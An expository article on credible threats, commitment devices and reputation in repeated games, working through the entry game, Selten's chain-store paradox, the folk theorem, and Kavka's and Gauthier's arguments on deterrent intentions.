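# Credible threats, forgiveness and reputation in repeated games

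## What a threat of punishment is and what following through means

In game theory, a threat of punishment is a plan, announced by one player (the punisher) to another (the challenger), to impose a penalty if the challenger commits a certain act. Firms threaten price wars against new competitors, unions threaten strikes, and states threaten retaliation against attack. The penalty usually hurts both sides. A price war cuts the profits of the firm that starts it, and workers lose their wages when they strike. Following through means imposing the penalty after the challenger has committed the act despite the threat.

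Punishing a challenger also hurts the punisher, so the punisher's interests change once the challenger acts. Before the act, the punisher gains if the challenger believes the threat. Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the threat achieves the purpose, not its fulfilment, so the more certain the punishment looks beforehand, the less likely the punisher is to have to impose it. After the act, the punishment can no longer prevent anything. The punisher would rather not impose it, and its earlier commitment is the only motive left for doing so. Both sides then have an interest in avoiding the punishment, although they may want to do so in different ways.

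Schelling uses the word "threat" narrowly, for a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since calling the police suits him anyway, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. In ordinary usage, both are threats. Game theorists call a threat credible if the punisher would find it in its interest to carry it out once challenged. A bluff is a threat that the punisher does not intend to carry out. A threat can therefore lack credibility without being a bluff, as when a government sincerely intends to retaliate even though doing so would be ruinous for it.

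Whether the challenger believes the threat is a separate question. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes threats that are persuasive by nature, threats that a government has to make persuasive, and threats that will look like bluffs whatever it does. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody needed to ask whether he had weighed the costs. But declaring war on Germany over Poland was a policy decision, and an observer could reasonably have doubted beforehand that Britain would do it.

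### The entry game

A simple model captures the punisher's problem. Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, told it as a story about a chain store and its would-be competitors, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of lecture slides, still uses it as the canonical example. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs with two letters. A monopolist earns *a*, which is greater than 1, if the entrant stays out of its market. The entrant earns *b*, which lies between 0 and 1, if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and *b* − 1 if the monopolist fights. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2, and with the monopolist as punisher and the entrant as challenger, the game looks like this:

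| What happens | Challenger gets | Punisher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Challenger enters, punisher gives way | 1/2 | 0 |
| Challenger enters, punisher fights | −1/2 | −1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only its own plan. In one, the challenger enters and the punisher gives way. In the other, the punisher plans to fight any entry and the challenger, expecting this, stays out. As Kreps and Wilson point out, the plan to fight does not lower the punisher's payoff as long as no entry occurs. But the punisher would regret having to carry it out after an entry, since fighting yields −1 and giving way yields 0. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires each player's plan to be in its own interest at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, and only the equilibrium with entry meets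 this requirement.

If a challenger is unsure what the punisher will do, it may expect a fight with some probability *x*. Entry then brings it *b* with probability 1 − *x* and *b* − 1 with probability *x*, an average of *b* − *x*, while staying out brings 0. The challenger therefore stays out when *x* is greater than *b*. With *b* = 1/2, it stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not, so the punisher can deter entry even if the challenger isn't certain of a fight. If the market were more tempting, with *b* = 0.9, the challenger would stay out only if it thought the probability of a fight was greater than 0.9.

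A harsher punishment can deter a challenger even when it is less likely to be carried out. If a fight lowered the challenger's payoff by 4.5 instead of 0.5, a probability of fighting just over one in ten would keep it out. Schelling argues that a threat large enough to succeed never has to be executed, so it can be "too large" only if its size makes the challenger doubt it. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that a plausible threat must hurt its target more than its maker. The entry game supports his view. A fight lowers the punisher's payoff by 3 compared with an undisturbed monopoly and the challenger's by only 1/2 compared with staying out, yet the threat works on any challenger that believes it.

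The punisher in this game lacks a commitment, a step that removes the option of giving way or makes it less attractive. Giving way is worth 1 more to the punisher than fighting, so fighting would become its better choice if it visibly and irreversibly attached a penalty of more than 1 to giving way. A player's Stackelberg payoff, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the payoff it could earn by publicly committing to its best strategy before the other side moves. For the punisher in the entry game this is 2, because a challenger that knows it will face a fight stays away. A punisher that cannot commit, and whose motives the challenger knows for certain, gets 0. Being believed is therefore worth 2 to the punisher in each round, while each fight lowers its payoff by 1.

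### Repetition, reputation and monitoring

A punisher that plays only once has no later challengers to deter. If it plays many times, the loss from fighting in one round may be made up in later rounds. The value of those later gains depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round. Suppose that one fight would keep every later challenger out for ever, and that giving way would bring them all in. The punisher loses 1 now by fighting and gains 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, or 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. The gain exceeds the loss when δ is above 1/3. Kreps and Wilson find the same threshold, 1/(*a* + 1), in their version of the repeated game, where an ordinary monopolist with a δ below it gives way at the first entry.

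Schelling adds that a punisher can stake its reputation on a threat only if the present dispute is connected to later ones. It can sometimes create that connection by dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. Few recipients of foreign aid will believe that a donor would end the whole programme, because that would hurt the donor too. But a donor that cuts its aid a little for each small misuse of funds can show early, and at little loss to itself, that it will do the same for later misuses.

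The other standard model of punishment over time is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. A player that defects while the other cooperates gets T = 5, and the cooperator gets S = 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Players can sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives as the most familiar example an equilibrium in which patient players cooperate in every round because any defection would lead to mutual defection in every later round. With these payoffs, a defector gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so the threat deters defection when the discount factor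 δ is at least 1/2.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player is both punisher and challenger. The monopolist loses profit in the round in which it fights, but a player that punishes by defecting loses nothing in that round, because defection is always the better reply. It instead gives up the cooperation that it might have restored. The threat to defect forever is credible even in the strict sense, because a player that expects the other to defect does best to defect too. Both players would still gain from calling off the punishment, so they have a reason to forgive, which means returning to cooperation after an offence without imposing the full punishment.

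"Reputation" has two meanings in this literature, as Mailath and Samuelson explain. In the looser one, a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma "has a reputation" for cooperating until it first defects. This describes an equilibrium but adds nothing to the analysis. Because every round of such a game starts from the same position as the last, a long record of tough or honest conduct gives nobody a reason to expect more of it. Past conduct can inform expectations under the stricter meaning, where the challenger is unsure what kind of player it faces. The challenger assigns a prior probability *p* to a commitment type, a punisher that always follows through. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this is a monopolist that prefers fighting to giving way. Reputation is then the challenger's current probability that the punisher is a commitment type, which the challenger revises after each act it observes.

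If the prior probability that the punisher is a commitment type is 10 per cent, and an ordinary punisher would fight half the time, the challenger expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With *b* = 1/2, it stays out, even though it is 90 per cent sure that the punisher is ordinary. If a bolder challenger enters and the punisher fights, the punisher's reputation rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 18 per cent, by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence). If the punisher gives way, its reputation drops to zero, because a commitment type never gives way.

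All this assumes that the players can see what happened. Monitoring is what they can observe of each other's past acts. It is perfect if they see every act and imperfect if they see only noisy signals, as when customers have to infer a firm's effort from indirect evidence. Deterrence requires the punisher to detect the offence and later challengers to be able to detect the punishment. Schelling therefore advises attaching threats to visible acts, if necessary ones that do not matter in themselves. For example, a law may have to penalize carrying weapons because their use is harder to observe. The punishment should also have an effect that is easy to see.

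### Three ways of not following through

A punisher that has imposed no punishment may be in any of three situations, and a bare count of punishments does not distinguish them.

The threat may have worked, so that nobody ever tested it. The punisher then collects its payoff of 2 and has no offence to punish. It has not failed to follow through, but an outsider cannot tell from its record whether it would have fought or was bluffing. In Kreps and Wilson's model, challengers learn nothing from a round without entry, so a reputation of 10 per cent stays at 10 per cent.

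The punisher may also openly let an offence pass. In the entry game this immediately saves it 1, but in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium it loses more than that later, except near the end of the game. Later challengers treat the lapse as proof of weakness, and nothing the punisher does afterwards changes their minds. The result is this severe because the model assumes that a commitment type never lets an offence pass. In Schelling's account, the punisher may be able to limit the damage. A concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud, so the punisher looks for an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation of the commitment that the challenger finds convincing. Vague threats leave room for such excuses, but a challenger can see the loophole in advance and will expect the punisher to use it.

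An offence may also pass where nobody can see it. Perhaps onlookers never hear of the offence, or they hear of it and cannot tell whether a penalty followed. The punisher then saves the cost of punishing while its reputation among them stays where it was. The offender itself will usually know, however, so concealment is more use against a succession of different challengers than against a single one that keeps coming back. (When everyone sees everything, Kreps and Wilson note, this difference has no effect on the equilibrium of their basic model.)

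If nobody can detect when a punisher has been lenient, the punisher also cannot prove that it has been severe, which makes its threats harder to believe. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan of American aid to Europe, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not yet set the base figures, and would have to set them by judgement rather than by formula, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling reports that the plan suffered from implausibility. His logic is sound, but he gives no measure of how recipients reacted.

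The frequency of punishment has to mean the share of offences that a player punishes, not the number of punishments. A monopolist that has fought once in twenty years may have fought the only entrant it faced, or only one of fifty.

There are four main views on what a punisher should do. The first is that it should make only threats it would profit from carrying out, because challengers will ignore the others. Selten's backward reasoning from a known last round supports this view. The second, which owes much to Schelling, is that the punisher should use a commitment device that makes giving way either impossible or worse for it than punishing. The third, supported by Kreps and Wilson's model, is that the punisher need only look committed, since even a slight suspicion that it likes to fight can keep challengers out. The fourth, associated with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and variants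 of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), is that the punisher should forgive some offences, because two players who answer every defection in kind can go on punishing each other long after the original offence.

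## The view that an unprofitable threat should be ignored

The first of the four views holds that a challenger should work out what the punisher would gain from punishing and ignore whatever the punisher said beforehand. If punishing would leave the punisher worse off, the threat is empty, and a punisher that understands this won't make it. Selten gave this view its formal basis in 1965, when he introduced subgame perfection to rule out Nash equilibria that make no economic sense, according to Econlib's biography of him.

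### Why an untested threat can look sound

In the entry game, the equilibrium in which the challenger stays out holds only because the punisher never has to carry out its plan to fight. Subgame perfection requires that plan to be the punisher's best choice even after entry. The only part of the game left at that point (the "subgame") is the punisher's choice between −1 for fighting and 0 for giving way, so it would give way. The challenger knows these payoffs, so it expects this and enters. Announcing a fight in advance does not change this, because the payoff from fighting is still −1.

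Economists applied similar reasoning to real price wars. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) report in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that much of the profession thought it irrational for a firm to cut prices to drive out a rival. The price cuts are expensive, and a rival that knows they are temporary is unlikely to leave. Even if it leaves, the return of high prices may attract another. Milgrom and Roberts reject the general conclusion, but they accept the criticism for models with only one entrant. If that entrant entered despite the threat, the incumbent would typically earn more by sharing the market than by cutting prices.

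Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, objects that the result depends on how the game is drawn. The punisher's choice matters only if the challenger enters, so one could just as well have the punisher move first and secretly choose whether to fight or give way. If the challenger believes that the punisher has chosen to fight, it does best to stay out, and the equilibrium with the threat passes a test closely related to subgame perfection.

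Trockel concedes, rightly it seems, that this does not make the threat more plausible in a single encounter. The punisher never earns more by planning to fight than by planning to give way, and it earns less if the challenger enters, so it would plan to give way if it saw any chance of entry. The redrawn game also leaves out the punisher's chance to change its mind after entry, which is the source of the whole difficulty.

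### Twenty challengers in a row

Repetition ought to help the punisher. Selten's chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees each decision and the chain store's response. With the payoffs used so far, the chain store would earn 40 if all 20 stayed out. A fight in the first town would lower its payoff by only 1, which seems a small loss if it deters the other 19.

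Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, leads to the opposite conclusion. No challenger comes after the 20th, so the chain store has no one left to deter and will give way. The 20th challenger therefore enters, whatever happened in the other towns. This means a fight in the 19th town can't keep the 20th challenger out, so it would cost the chain store 1 and bring in nothing. The chain store gives way there too, and the 19th challenger, foreseeing this, enters. A fight in the 18th town can't change what happens in the last two, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 challengers enter, the chain store fights none of them, and it earns 0.

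A longer series makes no difference if everyone knows where it ends. With 2,000 towns, the chain store would still earn 0 out of a possible 4,000. Its record does not matter either. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a challenger that had watched the chain store fight every earlier entrant would still have to predict that it would give way next time.

Trockel shows how odd this is by imagining that the first seven challengers trust the logic, enter, and each meet a fight. The eighth must then decide whether to trust it too. If it and the next eight challengers all stay out, then on the payoffs used here the chain store has lost 7 and gained 18. That net gain of 11 is more than the 0 it would have earned by always giving way. So the eighth challenger can expect a fight without assuming the chain store is irrational.

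### Selten's doubt and his explanation

Selten would not have followed the induction. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his statement that in the chain store's position he would follow "deterrence theory", which means fighting early entrants and giving way only near the end. Suppose the chain store plans to fight in the first 17 towns and give way in the last three. If the first 17 challengers all stay out, it earns 34. Each fight lowers this total by 3, so the chain store could fight 11 of them and still finish with 1 if the other six stayed out.

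Selten also explained the induction to colleagues. In his experience, mathematically trained people recognized that it was valid but would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". This is anecdotal evidence against the simplest explanation, that people fight entrants because they don't understand the argument.

Selten's own explanation is that people make decisions at three levels. At the routine level, they do what worked in situations that seem similar. At the imagination level, they picture how each option might affect the course of events. At the reasoning level, they state their assumptions and draw conclusions from them. The levels can produce different answers, and a person chooses between them by routine, so somebody can know the rational solution and not act on it. Selten thought that extra motives arising during play could instead explain the behaviour in a prisoner's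 dilemma with a known last round, but he found this explanation less satisfactory for the chain store.

If Selten is right about how people decide, the induction remains valid, but a challenger can't safely rely on it. An early challenger with *b* = 1/2 gains 1/2 by entering if the chain store reasons back from the 20th town and accommodates, and loses 1/2 if the chain store fights because it imagines this will frighten later challengers. It should enter only if it thinks the chain store is more likely to accommodate than to fight. The chain store has good reason to fight if its challengers take a fight as a warning.

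### Objections to the induction

Some critics attack the logic itself. A related puzzle, the centipede game, makes their objection easier to see. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue, and the sums at stake grow as it goes on. In the 100-move version that Kaneko and Ishikawa analyse, each player gets 2 if the first player stops at once and 202 if nobody ever stops. But whoever is about to move always gets slightly more by stopping than by letting the other player stop next. Under backward induction, the first player therefore stops at once.

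The social theorist Jon Elster objected that this reasoning starts from a last round that rational players would never reach. Reaching it would mean that at least one player is irrational, but the induction requires both to be rational. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger criticizes the passage in his essay *A Case Study in Math (and Logic!) Abuse by a Social Scientist*. One defense of the induction is that it only establishes what a rational player would do if they reached the last round, which does not require that anyone will.

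Elster's objection applies differently to the chain store. The 20th town gets its turn whatever happens, so nobody has to imagine an impossible round. But the induction also requires the 20th challenger to enter after 19 fights, and so to remain certain that the chain store is rational even though a rational chain store would not have fought. Deterrence depends on what challengers conclude from those fights, and the assumption that they would stay certain is hard to defend.

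Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that a player should assign its own probabilities to every later move, as in a decision problem with no opponent, and then work backwards, rather than treat later moves as certain. Very little doubt can then change the chain store's choice. Suppose that a fight in the first town lowers each later challenger's probability of entering by *d*, and that the chain store plans to give way to every later entrant. The fight costs 1 and gains an average of 2*d* in each of the 19 later towns, so it is profitable if *d* exceeds 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points.

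The induction assumes common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows the payoffs, knows that everybody knows them, and so on without limit. Milgrom and Roberts construct an example with two challengers in which the first stays out even though it and the punisher both know that the punisher would do better by giving way, and both know that they both know it. The threat works because the punisher is unsure what the second challenger knows. Milgrom and Roberts, like Kreps and Wilson, use such gaps in knowledge to build the reputation solution to the paradox, which the third view relies on.

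### An endless series of challengers

The first view does not always advise against costly threats. If the series of challengers has no known end, fighting can be in the punisher's interest even when everybody knows its payoffs. Suppose that each challenger stays out as long as the punisher has never given way, and that after a single lapse every later challenger enters. Those expectations gave the threshold of 1/3 for δ in the earlier calculation. With any monopoly payoff *a*, a fight against an unexpected entrant costs 1 now and brings in *a*δ + *a*δ² + … = *a*δ/(1 − δ) later, while giving way brings 0 throughout. Fighting is therefore at least as good when *a*δ ≥ 1 − δ, or

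δ ≥ 1/(1 + *a*).

If a fight reduced the punisher's payoff by *c* instead of 1, the same steps would give δ ≥ *c*/(*a* + *c*). With *a* = 2 and *c* = 10, fighting would be worthwhile only if the punisher's δ were at least 5/6.

The plan also has to be in the punisher's interest after a lapse. All challengers will then enter no matter what it does, so it gains nothing by fighting and gives way, as they expect. Milgrom and Roberts prove in an appendix that these strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the endless game. They state the condition for any payoffs as a strict inequality, and with the payoffs used here δ must be above 1/3.

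Deterrence depends more on having no known last round than on the number of challengers. If the punisher is perfectly patient and δ is the probability that another challenger will come, then a δ of 1/3 means it expects only half a further challenger on average. Deterring a challenger is worth 2, so the expected gain is 1, which just covers the cost of a fight. A chain store that is certain of exactly 19 more challengers cannot deter any of them, because it knows which one is the last. Firms and governments seldom know that, so the endless game often describes their position better.

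But the endless game has other equilibria. If every challenger will enter regardless of the record, the punisher gains nothing by fighting, and if the punisher never fights, every challenger gains by entering. This pair of plans is also subgame perfect, however patient the punisher is. Milgrom and Roberts find uncountably many more. In one type, a patient punisher lets in, for example, every tenth challenger and keeps out the others by threatening to fight them. They conclude that subgame perfection "lacks any effective predictive power" here. No fight ever takes place in these equilibria, so they also can't explain real price wars, such as those that British and American government inquiries found in ocean shipping.

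### The folk theorem and its bad equilibria

The folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, shows that requiring threats to be credible rules out little. A player's minmax payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. Informally, the theorem states that if players are patient enough, any set of average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its minmax payoff. Under some further conditions, the equilibrium can be subgame perfect, which means that all the threats supporting it are credible. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the minmax payoff is 1. Patient players can average 3 each by always cooperating, but they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where they average barely more than 1.

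In one extreme thought experiment, a hundred prisoners each have a dial that they can set from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings, and everybody suffers in proportion to it. All of them would be comfortable at 30, yet all set their dials to 99. Their rule is that if anyone chooses a setting below the expected one, everybody chooses 100 in the next round and then returns to 99. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees, to 98.31, for one round, but the next round is 1 degree hotter than usual, so the prisoner leaves the dial at 99.

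This threat passes Selten's test. A prisoner who refused to join in the punishment and chose 30 would lower that round's temperature from 100 to 99.3, a gain of 0.7, but would cause another round at 100 instead of 99, again a loss of 1. Any prisoner with a δ of at least 0.7 therefore prefers to help punish. Every threat in the rule is credible, even though the rule makes everyone miserable.

In the dialogue that presents this example, one speaker argues, before the prisoners appear, that costly punishment is useless because patient players can already sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by withholding it from defectors. Another way to hurt each other only lowers everybody's minmax payoff, which makes worse equilibria possible but no better ones. This holds for very patient players, but harsher punishments can also deter less patient ones. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the threat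 of earning 1 for ever deters defection when δ is at least 1/2. If players could credibly hold a defector to −1 for ever, a δ of 1/3 would be enough.

A reader of the dialogue complained instead that it does not stress enough how contrived its starting point is. The theorem shows that the prisoners could be stuck at 99, not that any real group would get there. It also does not address whether they could agree to call off the punishment, a problem that belongs to the fourth view. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the good equilibria. In an endless game, a punisher that makes only credible threats may keep out every challenger or none, depending on what the challengers already expect of it.

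## The view that a punisher should bind itself to follow through

A punisher that makes only profitable threats depends on what challengers already expect of it. On the second view, a punisher can change those expectations by changing its own position beforehand, so that once a challenger acts, punishing is its only option or its better one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, calls this a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school and then repeatedly saw it at work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

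His main example is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows this. The buyer's threat to walk away from any price above $16,000 isn't credible, because he would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000 in all, so he would walk away, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale gives in. The buyer deceives nobody, because he makes his claim true, which makes it easier to prove, and then shows the seller the bet.

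### Schelling's devices

In the entry game, the punisher gives way because giving way yields 0 and fighting yields −1. The most direct way to bind itself is to remove the option of giving way. If the punisher can only fight, a challenger that knows this stays out, and the punisher gets 2. Schelling gives the examples of a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, a small force of troops placed where it cannot escape, and a person who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off. He borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the last point at which somebody could have prevented the harm. The punisher gives up its own last clear chance and leaves the decision to the challenger.

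But the commitment has to be conditional, because a punisher that will do harm whatever the challenger does gives the challenger no reason to comply. In one of Schelling's games, the player making the threat must also promise to hold back if the other side complies, because it would otherwise gain by exploiting that compliance. The entry game needs no such promise, since there is nobody to fight if the challenger stays out.

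A penalty leaves the punisher free to give way but makes doing so worse. The punisher in the entry game could create such a penalty by signing a contract to pay a third party whenever it gives way, but the two could renegotiate. Suppose the penalty is 2 and a challenger enters anyway. The punisher is about to fight, which would leave the third party with nothing, so the third party should accept even a small sum to cancel the contract. The punisher would pay up to 1 to cancel it, and would then give way. Schelling sees the same flaw in the house buyer's bet, where the seller could offer the third party a little money to release the buyer. He suggests betting with so many people that nobody could gather them all.

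Punishers can also delegate to an agent who has instructions that nobody can change in time, or whose interests differ from their own. If a monopolist pays its manager a bonus for fighting entrants and spares him the losses, he gains by fighting even though the firm gets −1. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the company needs to protect its reputation for future accidents.

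Staking a reputation adds a future loss to the present choice, as in the endless version of the entry game, where a single lapse brings in every later challenger. This device requires publicity, since outsiders must learn of both the threat and what became of it. A union that bargains with many firms can stake its reputation in each negotiation, while a firm that deals with only one union has no wider audience, and may try to keep the talks secret to deprive the union of this advantage. (A punisher may also profit from merely seeming to be committed, which is the third view.)

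Some punishments would harm the punisher so badly that no ordinary penalty for backing down could make them worth carrying out. The punisher can still create a risk of them, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. An article published by the History News Network illustrates this with two people at the edge of a cliff, one of whom will win a large prize when the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump and take the other along, but they can dance closer to the edge, and the one willing to bear more risk of an accident wins.

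Suppose that the prize is worth 10 to one of them and 5 to the other, and that each would lose 100 by falling. A risk *r* of falling is worth taking for a prize *v* only if (1 − *r*)*v* is greater than 100*r*, which means *r* must be below *v*/(*v* + 100). The limit is about 9.1 per cent for the first person and 4.8 per cent for the second. If the first dances near enough to create a 5 per cent risk, the second does better to give in. By the same reasoning, a 60 per cent risk, which the article suggests might be a credible threat, would be worth taking only if the prize were worth more than one and a half times the loss from falling.

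A punishment that starts small and grows has a similar advantage. Schelling notes that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The landlord has finished acting while the harm is still minor, and the tenants decide how long it lasts. Schelling thinks this tactic may have led de Gaulle's forces to leave a province of northern Italy in June 1945.

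Schelling's evidence for this consists of illustrations, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether somebody used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to support his approach. His logic does not depend on those cases, but any claim that governments often bind themselves successfully depends on them. He also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments. Most of the available ways are ambiguous or work only occasionally.

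### Anger as a guarantee

A punisher might also pretend to want revenge so badly that it would ignore the damage to itself. Schelling suspected that this pretence comes most easily to people who really are vengeful. In the late 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that real emotions can guarantee threats. An angry person wants to retaliate even at a loss, so anger, like the house buyer's bet, makes giving way less attractive. Frank added that anger shows in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, so a hot temper can deter people who have never provoked it.

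*Credible Threats*, a working draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), models how a mere message could produce this effect. In one of its games, the first player can share, which gives it $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives it $17 and the second player $3. The second player can answer a grab by reducing both payoffs to zero. Its frustration is the difference between what it expected to get and the most it can still get, so a grab frustrates it by 10 if it expected $13 and by 0 if it expected the grab. For a player who expected $13, accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes it want to hurt the other player. Punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018.

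A threat can therefore help make itself credible. If the first player believes the threat, and the second player knows this, the second player expects the first to share and will be angrier if the first player grabs instead. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone expects a grab, nobody gets angry and the second player accepts. The threat moves the players from that equilibrium to the one with deterrence.

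Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 participants at Virginia Tech, each of whom played 20 rounds with changing partners. First players shared in 58.2 per cent of games when second players could send them messages and in 40.8 per cent when they could not. In the basic version of the game, first players shared 65.8 per cent of the time after a threat and 46.4 per cent after other messages. Second players punished 43.1 per cent of grabs when they had made a threat and 17.7 per cent when they had not. This link between threatening and punishing persisted in an analysis that controlled for differences between individuals, which matters because second players chose whether to threaten, and those who did may have been more willing to punish anyway.

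Even so, second players who had made a threat left most grabs unpunished. Second players were also less willing to punish when it cost them more. In the basic game without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when this cost them $1 and 8 per cent when it cost them $5. Anger thus made threats more credible than the standard theory allows, but it did not reliably lead players to carry out expensive ones, at least at these low stakes.

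### Can a rational punisher mean its threat?

Suppose a punisher has no commitment device and relies on its own resolve. It loses 10 if it is attacked, and another 20 if it retaliates. If it makes no threat, the chance of an attack is 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it sincerely intends to retaliate and says so, the chance falls to 0.1. It would then lose 30 if attacked, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The punisher therefore does better by forming the intention, but after an attack it would do better to drop the intention and lose 10 instead of 30.

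Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examines a moral version of this problem. A nation can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. The nation would therefore have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention can be right although carrying it out would be wrong. People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also influences other people's behaviour, and if it deters them, the act never takes place. Anthony Kenny argued that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill the innocent. Kavka replies that the principle behind this argument, that it is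 wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, is least reliable in such cases.

The same split occurs in matters of self-interest. A small country may deter an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when resisting would be suicidal. Kavka calls this disposition rational in one sense, because having it serves the country's aims, and irrational in another, because it disposes the country to act against its own view of what it has most reason to do.

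Kavka then argues that a fully rational and moral agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. Intending an act rationally involves being moved by reasons for doing it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. It can pledge to retaliate, but then it is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, it would have to change its values, perhaps through re-education, until it preferred revenge to the lives of the innocent. It might instead hand the decision to people known to be eager to punish, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Kavka's argument therefore leads back to Schelling's devices, with the punisher's altered future self as another kind of agent to whom it can delegate.

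The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this split between intention and act. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reports that he argued in 1984 that intending to retaliate is rational if it gives the agent the best prospects, and that if the intention is rational, so is the act. By this reasoning, a punisher in the example that adopted the policy to reduce its expected loss from 5 to 3 should retaliate after an attack, even though this raises its loss from 10 to 30. A punisher that would reconsider at that point could not have formed the intention, and its expected loss would have been 5.

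Brams and Kilgour reply that this calculation is sensible only if precommitments guarantee that the threat will be carried out. Their objection is strong because the figure of 3 is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no attack. That average doesn't give a punisher that has been attacked, and is still free to stop, a reason to follow through. If a device removes that freedom, the punisher no longer has a decision to justify.

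Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends a similar principle with a story about two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before the second's, and each would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the second farmer's help. The second knows this and will help only if the first sincerely assures him that he will return the favour. Gauthier argues that the first farmer should judge whole courses of action. He can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because to give it sincerely he must intend to keep it. His best course is to give the assurance and keep it, which gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

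Someone might object that it is rational for the farmer to convince himself he has sufficient reason to help, but that this belief, though useful, would be false. Gauthier finds it troubling that a person who successfully acts on his reasons should expect to do worse by his own aims than he could have. But he concedes that no account of reasons prevents this in every case, because people deliberate at different times.

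The comparison with the farmers only weakly supports following through on a threat. The first farmer does better by giving and keeping his assurance than by harvesting alone. But a punisher that threatens, is attacked and retaliates loses 30, when it would have lost 10 if it had been attacked without making a threat. Gauthier made the best-known defence of carrying out a failed threat, but he later abandoned it. MacIntosh (2022) reports that his 1984 theory treated both assurances and retaliatory threats as rational to fulfil, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

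### Sincere threats and bluffs

Kavka and Gauthier both compare making a sincere threat with making none, but the punisher could also bluff. If the challenger believed the bluff as readily as a sincere threat, the chance of an attack would again be 0.1. The punisher would not retaliate if attacked, so its expected loss would be 0.1 × 10 = 1.

| What the punisher does | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
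|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Makes a sincere threat | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Bluffs and is believed | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Bluffing is better than sincerity even if a bluff is somewhat less convincing than a sincere threat. The expected loss from bluffing is ten times the chance of an attack, so it stays below the expected loss of 3 from sincerity as long as that chance is below 0.3. Suppose a challenger sees through the bluff with probability *z* and then attacks as often as if there had been no threat. The chance of an attack is then 0.1 + 0.4*z*, so sincerity is better only if challengers detect more than half of all bluffs (*z* > 1/2).

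The result also depends on the cost of retaliating. If retaliation cost 40 instead of 20, the sincere threat would lose 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, no better than making no threat. Bluffing would then do better than a sincere threat unless challengers detected every bluff.

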